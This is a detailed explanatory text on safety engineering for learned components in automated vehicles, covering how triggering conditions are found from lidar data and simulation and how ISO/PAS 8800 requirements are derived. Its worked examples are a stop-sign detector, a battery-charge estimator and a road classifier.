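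One way to help analysts imagine triggering conditions is to give them an ontology of the road, a structured vocabulary that sets out the kinds of road user, road structure, weather and visibility a car can meet, and how they relate to each other. Czarnecki and Kuwajima use such ontologies to select the conditions for their models and to divide the test data into classes. Becker and colleagues similarly fitted 210 scenario variables, from crash records and the 2019 document, into an existing taxonomy of ODDs. They meant it to stimulate brainstorming and warned against using it as a checklist.

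A vocabulary of this kind makes analysts less likely to overlook a condition such as hail, but it does not show which combinations of conditions matter. There are nearly 22,000 possible pairs of 210 variables, even before counting the values each variable can take. Graubohm and colleagues expect clear benefits from connecting STPA to a model of the ODD, but they add that more detailed scenarios slow down the people doing the analysis.

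## Finding triggering conditions in recorded data and simulation

Nobody can read the logic of a learned component from its design, so its weaknesses often show only in its errors. Engineers therefore also collect cases from recorded drives or a simulator in which the component went wrong, and look for what these cases have in common.

### Missed cars in lidar recordings

In *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving*, Adee, Gansch and colleagues (2021) searched for triggering conditions at Bosch using recordings from lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. Their test car had four lidar sensors on the corners of its roof and a neural network that detected other cars in the sensor data. They recorded mostly on European highways and compared the detections with labels marking the other cars' positions. They counted a labelled car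 as missed if no detection matched its position. They report about 20,000 labelled instances, although their counts for highway and urban roads add up to 200,508.

Two lidar experts first suggested what might cause misses, and the team drew these suspected causes as a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows run from each variable to the variables it influences. Arrows run to a miss from occlusion (another object hides part of the car), truncation (the car is partly outside the sensor's field of view) and reflection from the road. Weather acts indirectly by affecting the road surface and the light, which both affect reflection. A program could learn the arrows from data, but Adee, Gansch and Liggesmeyer (2021), in *Systematic Modeling Approach for Environmental Perception Limitations in Automated Driving*, relied on experts because the number of possible diagrams grows exponentially with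 the number of variables, and several diagrams can fit the same data equally well.

The probabilities come from counting. For each combination of causes, the estimated probability of a miss is the number of missed cars with that combination divided by the number of all cars with it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 400 cars in the data are largely occluded, not truncated and free of reflections, and that the detector missed 300 of them. Then

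P(miss | largely occluded, not truncated, no reflection) = 300 / 400 = 0.75.

Three misses among four such cars would also give 0.75, but that estimate would be very unreliable. The counts shrink quickly as the data is divided. To map the detector's performance, the team divided the area around the car into about 140 cells of 20 by 10 metres and learned separate probabilities for each. If there are 20,000 cars, an average cell has about 140, spread over 16 combinations of causes. The maps show fewer misses close to the test car, and many more for largely occluded cars than for fully visible ones, as one would expect.

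#### Looking where the network fits badly

Adee and colleagues searched for triggers that the experts had overlooked by looking for scenes that did not fit the network. They split the data at random, using 80% to learn the probabilities and 20% for testing. For each test car, they looked up the probability of the outcome, which might be 0.03 if a fully visible car was missed. They then calculated a p-value, the share of training cars whose outcome was at least as improbable.

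Suppose that, of 16,000 training cars, 200 had a less probable outcome than the test car and 300 had an equally probable one. Because of the ties, the p-value is a range, here from 200/16,001 to 501/16,001, or about 0.012 to 0.031. The whole range is below the chosen limit of 5%, so the test car counts as a surprise. A scene went to the experts if more than 5% of its cars were surprises, so one was enough in a scene with fewer than 20 cars.

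This left the experts with 3.7% of the test scenes on average, few enough to look at one by one. They examined 62 scenes for misses and saw a possible new trigger in 33. They saw none in the other 29 and attributed the surprise to chance, though they concede that a trigger might still be there. Traffic density and vehicle dimensions came up most often, 20 times each. They also listed vehicle activity (11 times), driving context (7), cars loaded on a trailer (5) and construction (2).

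The team then tested three candidates that had come up fairly often and had labels. For each one, they added an arrow to the network, relearned the probabilities and counted the flagged scenes. If the number fell, the new network fitted the data better. They also tried removing the arrow that ran from truncation to misses.

| Change to the network | Change in flagged scenes | Experts' conclusion |
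| --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic density influences misses | −24.52% | Accepted |
| Traffic density influences occlusion | −49.50% | Accepted |
| Traffic density influences reflection | +7.82% | Rejected |
| Vehicle activity (such as parked or moving) influences misses | +29.02% | Rejected |
| Context (highway or urban) influences misses | −4.20% | Inconclusive |
| Truncation no longer influences misses | +0.45% | Inconclusive |

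The experts could not decide about context because only 863 data points came from urban roads, against 199,645 from highways.

Traffic density is a modest discovery, because cars hide each other in dense traffic and the network already included occlusion. About three quarters of the flagged scenes also remained after the change. The cars on a trailer are a better example of what such a search might find, since few people would think of them by reasoning alone, but the team had no labels to test them with. Even traffic density is only a *potential* triggering condition, because the study does not examine what a vehicle would do after missing a car.

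Adee and colleagues state several limits of their method. A scene can be rare by chance, and a better fit does not prove that the network is complete. Traffic density might have its effect through an unmodelled third variable. The method also assumes that rare scenes occur in the test data and not in the training data, but in practice the two datasets are highly correlated.

That last problem can change a study's result. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, tested whether a lidar detector that keeps its share of wrong detections below a limit in clear weather still does so in rain, and likewise for near and far distances. When they treated every frame as independent evidence, the detector exceeded some of the limits in rain and at far distance. But successive frames of a drive resemble each other, and when they counted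 whole recorded sequences instead, neither of their two datasets was large enough to show that the detector met any limit, and no comparison showed that it exceeded one. A random split such as Adee's can put neighbouring moments of the same drive in both the training and test data. A truck carrying cars may then cause no surprise in the test data, because the probabilities already reflect the same truck a moment earlier.

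Recorded data also covers only the conditions that occurred during recording. *Model Based System Analysis Techniques to Determine Propagation Paths of Functional Insufficiencies* (Adee, 2023), a doctoral thesis that covers the lidar study at greater length, reports only slightly more misses in rain than in sunshine and suggests that the rain in the data was light. Heavy rain could still be a serious trigger for this detector, and the dataset would not show it.

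### Generating scenarios

Simulation can supply some of what the recordings lack. Testers usually start with an outline of a scenario, such as a car driving through a city at 20 to 60 km/h while a pedestrian crosses at 2 to 6 km/h. Scenario generation means choosing exact values, such as 43 km/h and 5 km/h, so that a simulator can run it.

The simplest way to choose the values is to draw them at random. This requires no theory about the system's weaknesses, so it can find failures that nobody suspected. If the draws follow the frequencies on real roads, testers can also estimate how often the failures occur. But random sampling is poor at finding rare failures. If one scenario in 10,000 causes a failure, a tester needs about 30,000 random runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

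Combinatorial testing divides a scenario into building blocks, such as road type, weather and kind of road user, and combines them systematically. Ten conditions with three values each have 59,049 combinations, but about 15 well-chosen scenarios can cover every pair of values at least once. The method is good at finding two-condition triggers, like the bend with a slower vehicle on it, and testers can see which combinations they have not tried. It can miss triggers that need three conditions or lie between the chosen values.

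Guided search uses earlier results to choose the next test. A program scores each run, for example by the smallest distance between the car and the pedestrian, and then looks for test values that make this distance smaller. Another version looks for values that shrink the area in which the car can still drive. Guided search finds failures quickly and locates the boundary between a near miss and a crash well. However, it can settle on the first weak spot it finds and miss a worse one, and the share of failures among its tests is not an estimate of how often the car fails on the road.

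*Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* reviews research published before 2023 on such methods. The reviewers found 892 articles, of which 159 were relevant. Besides the three approaches above, they identified methods that derive scenarios from recorded data, which were the most common, and methods in which experts set the values. Very few articles relied on random generation. The reviewers also derived two requirements from ISO 21448 and asked whether the scenarios meet them. The scenarios should cover the whole ODD and foreseeable misuse, and they should help reduce the number of hazardous scenarios, especially unknown ones.

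The reviewers found that none of the automated methods covered everything a real ODD might contain. The omissions included gravel, yellow lane markings, motorbikes, snow and a defective traffic light bulb. Guided search concentrates on hazardous scenarios but explores little, while combinatorial testing explores widely but does not target hazards. Scenarios taken from recorded data are realistic but depend heavily on what the dataset contains. The reviewers recommend combining the techniques, and they want a measure for judging any set of scenarios, regardless of how it was generated.

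The reviewers concede that no method can cover the real world completely, so every method was bound to fail that part of this strict test, though they accept that covering a limited ODD is possible. They also used expert judgement to decide which scenarios were hazardous, without running a car through them. Their recommendation to combine techniques still seems sound, because it is based on each technique's weaknesses and does not depend on complete coverage being possible.

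### Language models as generators

Many newer methods use language models, whose training text describes far more unusual situations than any analyst's list. The survey *Foundation Models in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes ChatScene, which uses GPT-4 to turn a written description of a dangerous situation into a script for a driving simulator. Another system, LLMScenario, uses GPT-4 to create dangerous trajectories from recorded highway traffic.

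A dangerous scenario is a useful test of a car's planner only if the car could avoid the crash, which rules out scenarios where another vehicle cuts in too late for any driver to avoid it. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by having a language model draft a formal specification of which vehicle attacks, which one responds and from what moment it may respond. A program checks the draft and returns errors for repair. A second program then makes the smallest change to existing traffic that satisfies the specification. It plans the attack against a car that has not yet reacted and then plans the response, because when both are optimised together, the car's safety terms can push the attacker away and cancel the attack.

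Zeng and colleagues compared their method with a conventional one in which engineers tune a weighted objective for each type of scenario. Their method used the same settings for every type, and its share of valid scenarios was 14 percentage points higher. It produced at least one valid scenario from written descriptions for 11 of the 16 types of pre-crash situation that the public data could express. Learned planners also failed more often on the generated scenarios than on the original traffic. Because the comparison tested the whole method, it is hard to tell how much of the gain is due to the language model. The method also works only with vehicle movements, so it cannot be used to identify what blinds a sensor.

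*A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, October 2026) gives language models a larger part, using one to propose each test in a guided search. Two models run in a loop on a laptop. One writes a scenario, the other criticises it, and the first revises it. A simulator then runs the result. If the system under test does badly enough, for example by succeeding in 45 or fewer of 50 runs, the first model next writes a similar scenario. Otherwise it writes one that differs from recent ones.

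Hodge and colleagues tested a robot that had to visit numbered tiles in a circular room in the right order without hitting obstacles. They compared 512 agentic scenarios with 512 from each of two random generators, one placing 1 to 10 obstacles and the other 5 to 10, and ran every scenario 50 times. The robot completed 82.0% and 79.6% of its runs in the two random sets. In the agentic set, it completed a smaller share, had more collisions and took longer paths.

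The comparison is uneven, because the language model usually chose 10 obstacles and 20 tiles, the most that the rules allowed, and in some scenarios it exceeded the limit on obstacles. A random generator that always used 10 obstacles and 20 tiles would have been a fairer baseline. Without one, it is unclear whether the model found clever layouts or just crowded ones. Hodge and colleagues were puzzled that the robot typically ended its runs with a higher reward in the agentic scenes, although it failed more often. They suspect that some revisions made scenes too easy, but the extra tiles may explain the result, because the robot earns a point for each correct tile and a scene with 20 tiles offers about twice as many points as an average random one.

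### From a failure to a triggering condition

When a test fails, engineers have to find out which part of the scenario mattered, and they begin by reproducing the failure. This can take many runs. Hodge and colleagues repeated each scenario because the robot chooses its actions partly at random. In one of their three worst scenes, only 7 of 50 runs ended in a timeout or at a wrong tile. If an engineer changes something in that scene and then sees ten good runs, the change may have done nothing, because at a failure rate of 14%, ten good runs in a row occur by luck about 22% of the time. Fifty good runs in a row would be much better evidence, because they would occur by luck only about 1 time in 2,000.

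The next step is to vary one factor at a time. Czarnecki and Kuwajima's objection, that it may be impossible to make a second image that differs only in the suspected condition, applies mainly to recordings. In a simulator, an engineer can easily move the sun and leave everything else unchanged. Suppose a car brakes for a sign on a bend in low sun. If either raising the sun or straightening the road stops the braking, both conditions belong to the trigger. The engineer has to start from the failing scene, because adding only low sun or only a bend to a harmless scene would produce no failure. Removing one factor at a time can also mislead. If a scene has both low sun and a dirty lens, and each is enough to cause the braking, removing either one changes nothing and both appear harmless.

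Hodge and colleagues grouped failed scenarios by the language model's descriptions of them and concluded that dense clusters of obstacles near the robot's starting point are a triggering condition. Their evidence is two scenes, one a revision of the other. According to its description, the revised scene has fewer obstacles near the start to make it more reliable, yet timeouts rose from 2 to 15 in 50 runs, while collisions fell from 144 to 89. The third scene among the worst also has reduced obstacle density near the centre, where the robot starts. These descriptions record what the model intended. Showing that the clusters cause failures would still require a test, such as moving the cluster away from the start and running the scene another 50 times.

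With recorded data, engineers have to separate cause from correlation by calculation. Adee did this for occlusion and traffic density, since dense traffic makes occlusion more common and may also cause misses in other ways. The idea is to calculate the miss rate for occluded cars separately at each traffic density, and then to average these rates according to how common each density is overall. In an invented example, dense and light traffic are equally common, but 80% of the occluded cars are in dense traffic. The detector misses 70% of occluded cars in dense traffic and 90% in light traffic. The observed miss rate for occluded cars is

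0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.74,

and the adjusted rate is

0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.80.

In one cell of Adee's map, the observed rate for largely occluded cars was 0.79 and the adjusted rate 0.95. Adee argues that a developer with a limit of 0.8 would have been wrong to accept the first figure. That is debatable, because if the vehicle will drive in the same mix of traffic, the observed rate better predicts how often it will miss occluded cars. The adjusted rate is the right one for estimating how much harm occlusion itself does, or what would happen on roads with different traffic. But it is correct only if the experts' diagram is correct, and a common cause missing from the diagram would distort the rate.

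### Common errors

Wrong labels can look like triggers. If an annotator marks a car where there is none, the detector correctly reports nothing, but this counts as a miss. The list of "novel triggering conditions" in the study by Adee and colleagues includes labelling errors, which came up eight times, although a labelling error is not a condition on the road. A missing label can also make a correct detection count as wrong. Patel and Jung show a detection that counts as wrong, but they cannot rule out that it marks a real object that nobody labelled. Such errors are probably not spread evenly, since annotators are likely to struggle with the same distant or half-hidden cars as the sensor. A bad label can therefore look like the trigger that an engineer expects to find, so someone should look at the raw data before adding an arrow to a network.

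Other failures exist only in the simulator. A simulated sign may reflect light in a way that no real sign does, and a layout may have no solution. When obstacles box in the robot of Hodge and colleagues, it tries to escape until time runs out or pushes an obstacle aside. A timeout there is not evidence of poor navigation, although the robot should arguably recognise that it is stuck. Hodge and colleagues acknowledge the gap between simulation and reality and note that people could build the same layouts in a real room, which would be the obvious check. Engineers can repeat a car's scenario on a test track or look for similar moments in recordings. If the failure never appears there, they should suspect the simulator, though a very rare condition may be missing from the recordings.

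Engineers can also describe a trigger too narrowly. Hodge and colleagues define a whole scenario as a triggering condition if running it breaks a safety rule, so each list of obstacle coordinates counts as a separate trigger. ISO instead defines a triggering condition as a specific condition of a scenario. If a developer retrains a detector on one sign at one bend until the braking stops, the same error may return at the next bend. To avoid this, engineers can vary each relevant factor until the failure disappears and record the range in which it occurs, such as when the sun is below a certain angle.

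The result is more useful when it is written in terms that people can recognise on the road. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) does this with rules for an image detector. One rule forbids using the detector on city streets on clear nights when visibility is within a certain range. A developer can add such a rule to the ODD and measure how often the condition occurs, but can do neither with a list of coordinates.

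## Setting requirements on a learned component under ISO/PAS 8800

Besides a list of triggering conditions, a team training a detector needs to know how often the detector is allowed to err in fog or low sun, which images to collect and what to test. ISO/PAS 8800 is a framework for answering these questions and recording why the answers are good enough.

ISO/PAS 8800 contains few fixed limits. ISO explains in the introduction that AI has too many uses in vehicles, and is developing too fast, for a general document to specify in detail what would make the residual risk acceptably low. The document therefore concentrates on principles for building an assurance argument for each project. It leaves hazard analysis and risk analysis to the vehicle-level standards, so the team building the learned component has to get its safety requirements from whoever does those analyses.

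| Clause | Subject |
| --- | --- |
| 6 | How AI fits into vehicle safety engineering, and a causal model of errors |
| 7 | Safety management and the AI safety life cycle |
| 8 | Assurance arguments |
| 9 | Derivation of AI safety requirements |
| 10 | Choice of AI technologies, architectural measures and development measures |
| 11 | Data |
| 12 | Verification and validation |
| 13 | Safety analysis |
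| 14 | Measures during operation |
| 15 | Confidence in development frameworks and tools |

*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) summarises the life cycle. The cycle begins with the assurance argument and the safety requirements, continues with data, training and testing, and extends to monitoring after release. The argument comes first because it determines what evidence the later steps must produce. Teams usually repeat the cycle several times.

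### Why a learned component errs

ISO's causal model has three parts: a chain of cause and effect, classes of root cause, and a classification of errors by their effect on safety. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) had already set out a full model of this kind. A problem in development, such as training data with too few signs in fog, leaves an insufficiency in the trained model. In use, a triggering condition such as fog exposes the insufficiency, and the model produces an error. A post-processing step, such as a plausibility check, may catch the error. Otherwise, the error causes a failure that can lead to an unsafe action.

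The chain in ISO/PAS 8800 starts a step earlier than the one in ISO 21448, with the reason for the insufficiency. Engineers can find the reason in the data sheet when a radar's field of view is too narrow, but when a neural network misses signs in fog, the cause could be the data, the design of the network or a change on the roads since training. The remedy depends on the cause, since more images of fog will not help a network whose input resolution is too low.

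Burton also gives a formal version of a requirement on a learned component, which he calls a safety contract. For every input that satisfies a set of assumptions A about the ODD and the rest of the system, the output must satisfy a set of guarantees G. Nobody can prove this for every possible image, so Burton replaces it with a probability:

P(G holds | A holds) ≥ AC.

AC is the lowest acceptable probability that the component meets its guarantees. Each input counts according to how often it occurs in the ODD, which makes the result depend heavily on how common the triggering conditions are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a detector fails on 20% of foggy images and 0.1% of all others, and that 1% of driving is in fog. Its failure rate on the road is

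0.01 × 0.2 + 0.99 × 0.001 ≈ 0.003,

or 0.3%. A test set without fog would give 0.1%, and one that is half fog would give 10%. All three figures describe the same detector. Burton concedes that nobody can know the distribution of inputs perfectly for automated driving, so every measured failure rate is an approximation.

### A requirement arrives from the vehicle

*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), published by the British standards body BSI, applies most of these steps to a stop-sign detector and restates many of ISO/PAS 8800's requirements. A pre-processing step cleans up each image from the car's video camera, and the detector draws a box around every sign and identifies its type. The results go into a database of objects, which a decision component uses to determine what the car should do.

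The vehicle-level analysis starts from the number of stop signs that the car may miss per 1,000 miles. To turn this into a requirement on the detector, engineers consider how many stop signs the car will meet, how many frames of detection the decision component needs for each sign, and how much distance the car needs to stop comfortably. Hawkins arrives at three requirements:

| Concern | Requirement on the detector |
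| --- | --- |
| Missed signs | Detect a stop sign on the car's path, in the correct location, in 95% of frames in which it is within 80 metres |
| False signs | Report no stop sign in more than 99% of frames where there is none |
| Position | Place the sign within 1.2 metres of its true position |

These limits make sense only together with the rest of the car. At an assumed 30 frames a second, a detector that just meets the limit on false signs could report a non-existent stop sign about every three seconds. The decision component must therefore wait for several detections before it brakes.

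A more serious weakness of the 95% figure, shared by the average miss rate in the braking example, is that it does not limit which frames the detector may miss. A detector can meet it and still miss one stop sign in 20 in every frame of the approach. Burton's possible guarantees include a maximum number of successive errors and an equal distribution of errors across classes of input. Either would bring the requirement much closer to what the vehicle needs.

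#### Defining the input space

The team also has to define the inputs to which the requirement applies. Hawkins divides this input space into a semantic part, which describes the world the car drives in and follows the ODD, and a syntactic part, which covers image properties such as size and resolution. The first version can be rough, and the team adds detail to the ODD description as it learns which features of the surroundings affect the detector.

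Triggering conditions can also produce requirements at this stage. As Hawkins restates the rule, a refined AI safety requirement has to trace back either to a requirement from the vehicle level, an assumption or a critical scenario, or to a root cause or influencing factor behind a functional insufficiency and its triggering conditions. If the desk analysis has identified fog as a potential triggering condition, the team can therefore write a requirement about fog even if the vehicle's designers mentioned only stop signs.

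### From the requirement to a score

Engineers who train detectors rarely measure errors in metres or in missed signs per 1,000 miles. Hawkins combines the three requirements in one common score, mean average precision (mAP). The score runs from 0 to 1 and reflects how many signs the detector finds, how many of its detections are correct and how well its boxes fit. The detector must score at least 0.90 for stop signs.

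The fit of a box is its intersection over union, the area that the predicted and true boxes share divided by the total area they cover. To justify the threshold of 0.90, Hawkins asks for evidence that a box which fails it also fails the 1.2-metre requirement. For safety, it seems more important to show that a box which passes will put the sign in the right place, and it may not. Suppose the car judges distance from the sign's apparent size, and the predicted box is 5% too wide and 5% too high. The intersection over union is then 1/1.05², or about 0.91, so the box passes. But the car will place a sign 80 metres away at about 76 metres, an error of nearly 4 metres.

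A single score also hides trade-offs, because a detector that misses signs can still score well if its boxes are very accurate. Hawkins acknowledges that users of such a score must understand how it weighs the separate requirements. Keeping the original requirements as additional tests would be a simple safeguard.

The second refined requirement is about robustness. The detector has to reach 0.90 across a range of conditions:

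| Feature | Levels |
| --- | --- |
| Rain | None, low, medium, high |
| Fog | None, low, medium, high |
| Angle of glare | None, 0, 30, 60 |
| Ambient light | Normal, bright, dark |
| Part of the sign hidden | None, 10%, 50% |
| Damage to the sign | None, minor, severe |

This is a list of potential triggering conditions in a form that a test engineer can use. It comes from studying the ODD and knowing what tends to cause errors in this kind of network. Hawkins calls it simplified, and it omits, for example, snow stuck to a sign. A condition missing here will probably be missing from the datasets and tests too, because both build on this list.

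### Architectural measures

The design of the surrounding system can make up for some of the detector's weaknesses. In Hawkins's car, the pre-processing step can reject an image that is too dark or noisy, or that shows signs of a damaged camera. The detector then never has to process such images, and the rejection can trigger a safe state for the whole vehicle. Other measures use a second source of information, such as a map that shows whether a stop sign is likely at the car's position.

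A known triggering condition helps the team choose among these measures. If low sun blinds the camera, a map is useful because the sun does not affect it, whereas a second camera pointing the same way would probably fail at the same time. The draft of August 2024 lists annex headings on redundancy, data unlike the training data, and matching a model's confidence scores to its accuracy, so ISO evidently considered a wide range of remedies. Each remedy has a drawback. For example, a filter that rejects every foggy image prevents misreadings in fog, but the car then has to stop or hand over to the driver whenever fog appears.

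### Datasets

Hawkins restates the rule that the team must analyse its datasets for insufficiencies that could violate a safety requirement. It must also be able to trace each dataset requirement to an AI safety requirement. Fog now becomes a demand for images of signs in fog. Hawkins's five dataset requirements cover relevance, accuracy, balance and completeness:

1. The images represent what the vehicle's own camera will produce.
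2. Every sign in them is one found on UK roads.
3. Every box encloses the whole sign, even where something hides part of it.
4. Every type of sign has the same number of samples.
5. The samples cover every viable combination of the conditions in the robustness requirement.

The example uses about 52,000 images taken on German roads, with 43 classes of sign. The team sets aside 20% of each class for internal tests and then checks the requirements one by one. The camera is a different model with comparable performance and the same resolution. The team deletes German signs that do not apply in the UK, trains the people who label the images and checks a random sample of their bounding boxes. It merges the rare warning signs for different animals into one class and leaves out some of the many speed-limit signs.

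Some of these checks are weaker than they look. Deleting German signs does not add the British signs that German roads lack. Most British signs also stand on the left of the road, and the detector may learn to expect them on the right, which would make an ordinary British road a potential triggering condition. Checking the list of sign types would not reveal this problem.

Completeness is harder still, because the six conditions have 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations, while 52,000 images divided among 43 classes of sign come to about 1,200 per class. Even if every image in a class showed a different combination, each class would lack hundreds of combinations. Some combinations, such as strong glare in the thickest fog, are not viable, but most are at least conceivable.

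In the example, the team finds too few images with heavy rain and adds synthetic ones. It uses simple mathematical models for fog and generative AI for rain and glare, and checks a random sample of the results. This fills the gaps in the dataset's statistics, but the detector learns to handle rain as the generator renders it. If real rain also leaves drops on the lens and the generator omits them, those drops will remain a triggering condition even though the dataset appears complete.

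The safety consultancy exida (2025) says in its training slides that it can be unclear how to meet the requirements on data. The example supports this, because a team can tell whether it has written a dataset requirement and linked it to a safety requirement, but it is much less clear when an image from another country and another camera is representative enough.

### Training and testing

The team starts from a network already used in a self-driving truck's perception system and trains many candidates. It discards those that do not meet the two refined requirements on the internal test data, then picks the one with the best trade-off between missed signs and false detections. That choice also depends on the vehicle, because the team must judge how much worse a missed sign is than needless braking.

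People who took no part in the development then assemble a separate verification dataset. It contains extra images from the extremes of each condition, and combinations that human drivers or earlier automated systems found difficult, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and poor light. Each triggering condition becomes a slice of the test data, and the team has to report the result for each slice separately. If a tenth of the images show fog and the detector scores 0.60 on them and 0.94 on the others, the overall figure is about 0.91, assuming that the score behaves like a simple average, and the detector would pass despite failing badly in fog.

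Small slices give little evidence, however. Even if a detector recognises every sign tested in a slice, a tester needs 59 independent signs to be 95% confident that it recognises at least 95% of such signs. Covering all 1,728 combinations would take about 102,000 stop signs. Teams will therefore have to choose which combinations matter most, and the best basis for choosing is existing knowledge of triggering conditions.

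Fog is particularly difficult for the camera in the example, so the team requires the detector to spot stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent human driver. The team adds increasing amounts of artificial haze to the images until the score drops below 0.90. The chosen model's score stays at or above 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5. This level is useful for comparing models, but it does not give visibility in metres. Before it can support the requirement, somebody has to establish what real fog it corresponds to and how well drivers recognise stop signs in that fog.

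After testing the component, the team has to test the integrated AI system and then confirm in the vehicle that it meets the original safety requirements. Hawkins's example stops at the component tests. Tests in the vehicle might well lead to different conclusions, because a missed frame matters only if the object database and the decision component fail to compensate for it.

### Analysing failures and building the argument

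When a test reveals errors, the team assesses how dangerous they are, looks for the root cause and decides on a remedy. Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025) write in *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* that the root cause may lie in the safety requirements, the dataset or the design of the model. If the detector misses half-hidden signs in fog, the requirement may have omitted that combination, the data may have contained too few examples, or the network may be unable to pick up such faint outlines.

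If no remedy within the component is good enough, the team has to report the insufficiency to the vehicle's designers, along with the part of the input space where it occurs. The designers may add another sensor or change the ODD, for instance by limiting the density of fog in which the car may operate. With such a change to the ODD, a triggering condition first suspected in the desk analysis becomes a measured limit on where the vehicle may drive.

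The results go into the assurance argument. Hawkins builds it from five fragments, which cover the requirements from the vehicle, the refined requirements, the data, the choice of model and the verification. Burton argues that a measured failure rate will typically not be enough, because no test set can fully represent a complex ODD. He also wants other evidence, including studies of the model's specific insufficiencies and proof that the post-processing catches the remaining errors. A low failure rate is more convincing if the team can also explain when and why the detector fails.

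*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles based on Assurance 2.0*, by Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025), uses a method that requires developers to write down "defeaters", which are reasons a claim might be false. They must then either refute each defeater or openly accept it as residual risk. For the stop-sign detector, an obvious defeater is that artificial haze may not affect the camera as real fog does, and writing this down would at least make someone responsible for checking it.

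### A battery estimator

ISO/PAS 8800 also applies to components that do not perceive the road. Skoglund and colleagues studied a neural network that estimates how much charge an electric car's battery holds from its voltage, current and temperature. An estimate that is too low can lead to overcharging, which heats the battery and in extreme cases causes thermal runaway. The researchers identify battery gas in the passenger compartment as the most severe hazard.

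The estimator, like an engine control unit, does not need ISO 21448, because it does not use sensors such as cameras or radar to interpret the vehicle's surroundings. ISO 26262 covers possible faults, and ISO/PAS 8800 covers the network's weaknesses.

Skoglund and colleagues put the network in a "safety cage", a simple conventional monitor that watches voltage and temperature and can block a dangerous estimate. If the monitor can intervene for every way the network can fail, engineers can assign it the safety requirements and develop it by the usual methods of ISO 26262. Otherwise the network keeps some of the requirements, as it does here for faults such as readings that are stuck at a plausible value or always off by the same amount.

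To see how sensitive the network is to input errors, they corrupted its inputs. The computer stores each reading as 64 bits, and they held one bit at 0 or at 1 from the start of a discharge cycle. They tested both values for 62 of the bits in each of the three inputs, which makes 372 cases. Errors in voltage disturbed the estimate most, followed by current and then temperature. The size of an input error was not enough to predict its effect on the estimate. Holding a bit at 0 distorted the temperature readings more than the voltage or current readings, but the temperature errors changed the predictions least, presumably because the network gives temperature little weight.

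The damage also depended on how full the battery was. When the eleventh bit of the voltage was stuck at 1, it had no effect until the charge fell below about 44%, and then it caused large errors. This happened because the inputs are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and in this number format the eleventh bit is already 1 for values from 0.5 upwards. At lower values the stuck bit can change the input, for example by multiplying 0.4 by four, to 1.6. A test that covered only a nearly full battery would have missed the problem.

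A one-line check would catch this error, since 1.6 is outside the permitted range. A high bit stuck at 0 is harder to catch because it turns the reading into almost exactly zero, which is within the range. The monitor would have to compare the reading with earlier ones or with other sensors. Skoglund and colleagues leave the evaluation of the monitor to future work, so the study shows why a monitor is necessary but not that this one is sufficient.

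Stuck bits are faults, so the experiment provides little evidence about functional insufficiencies. The network performs well on data from a battery at 25 °C. Cold weather or an old battery could be a triggering condition, as fog is for the stop-sign detector, even though nothing is broken. Skoglund and colleagues warn that training data is valid only for the conditions in which it was collected. Tests on cold and aged batteries would be the natural next step.

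### Components that receive no requirement

Since the process begins with a requirement from the vehicle level, a component that receives none may never go through it. Abbaspour and colleagues at Qualcomm describe how this can happen. Under ISO 26262, engineers rate a hazard by its severity, how often the situation occurs and how easily people can control it. A low combined rating leads to the label "quality management" (QM), meaning ordinary quality control is enough. Some teams conclude that a component with this label is irrelevant to safety.

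The example is a Level 2 function that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. A learned component checks whether the car is on a suitable road. If it mistakes a similar road next to the motorway for the motorway, the car offers the function in the wrong place, and the driver may accept. The rating under ISO 26262 is QM, partly because the driver remains responsible. But an accident could cause severe injuries, and people cannot always prevent it, so the developer still has to assess the residual risk under ISO 21448. Abbaspour and colleagues conclude that AI-based perception components need a SOTIF analysis whatever their ISO 26262 rating. This is convincing, because the QM rating depends on how rarely the situation occurs, and a learned component can make a rare situation regular on a particular stretch of road.

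They then derive nine requirements for the road-checking component, as a proof of concept. The component must classify the road correctly at least 99% of the time and make no more than one false classification in ten hours. It must also calculate, at least five times a second, its confidence that the car is inside the ODD. If this confidence falls below 0.80, the car must alert the driver and slow down.

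At five classifications a second, the component makes 180,000 in ten hours, so an accuracy of 99% would allow 1,800 errors, while the other limit allows one. The stricter limit makes the accuracy requirement redundant, unless a long run of wrong classifications counts as a single error. The confidence threshold is also surprisingly low. Burton explains that a well-calibrated score of 0.8 should mean an 80% probability of being correct, so the car could continue in hands-off mode with a one-in-five chance of being on the wrong road.

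### The missing component targets

*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, by Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), describes the safety work behind BMW's first Level 3 system, which drives by itself in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. Werling and colleagues make a more fundamental criticism of ISO/PAS 8800, which is that it assumes someone has already broken the vehicle's acceptable risk down into error rates for the AI component. Developers are supposed to do this under ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. But ISO 26262 is poorly suited to components that always have some errors, and ISO 21448 suggests the breakdown for Level 3 and above without explaining how to do it.

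Both examples above illustrate this. Hawkins does not give the permitted number of missed stop signs or the calculation that derives 95% of frames from it. Abbaspour and colleagues mention a possible vehicle-level target of one undesired event per million kilometres. At 100 km/h, one false classification in ten hours is one per 1,000 kilometres, so meeting that target means that at most one in 1,000 false classifications may lead to an undesired event. The actual share may be that low, since most false classifications probably occur where they do no harm, but the requirements do not show it. Abbaspour and colleagues propose to measure the resulting risk in validation and tighten the requirements if it is too high. This can work, but the team learns late whether its targets were right.

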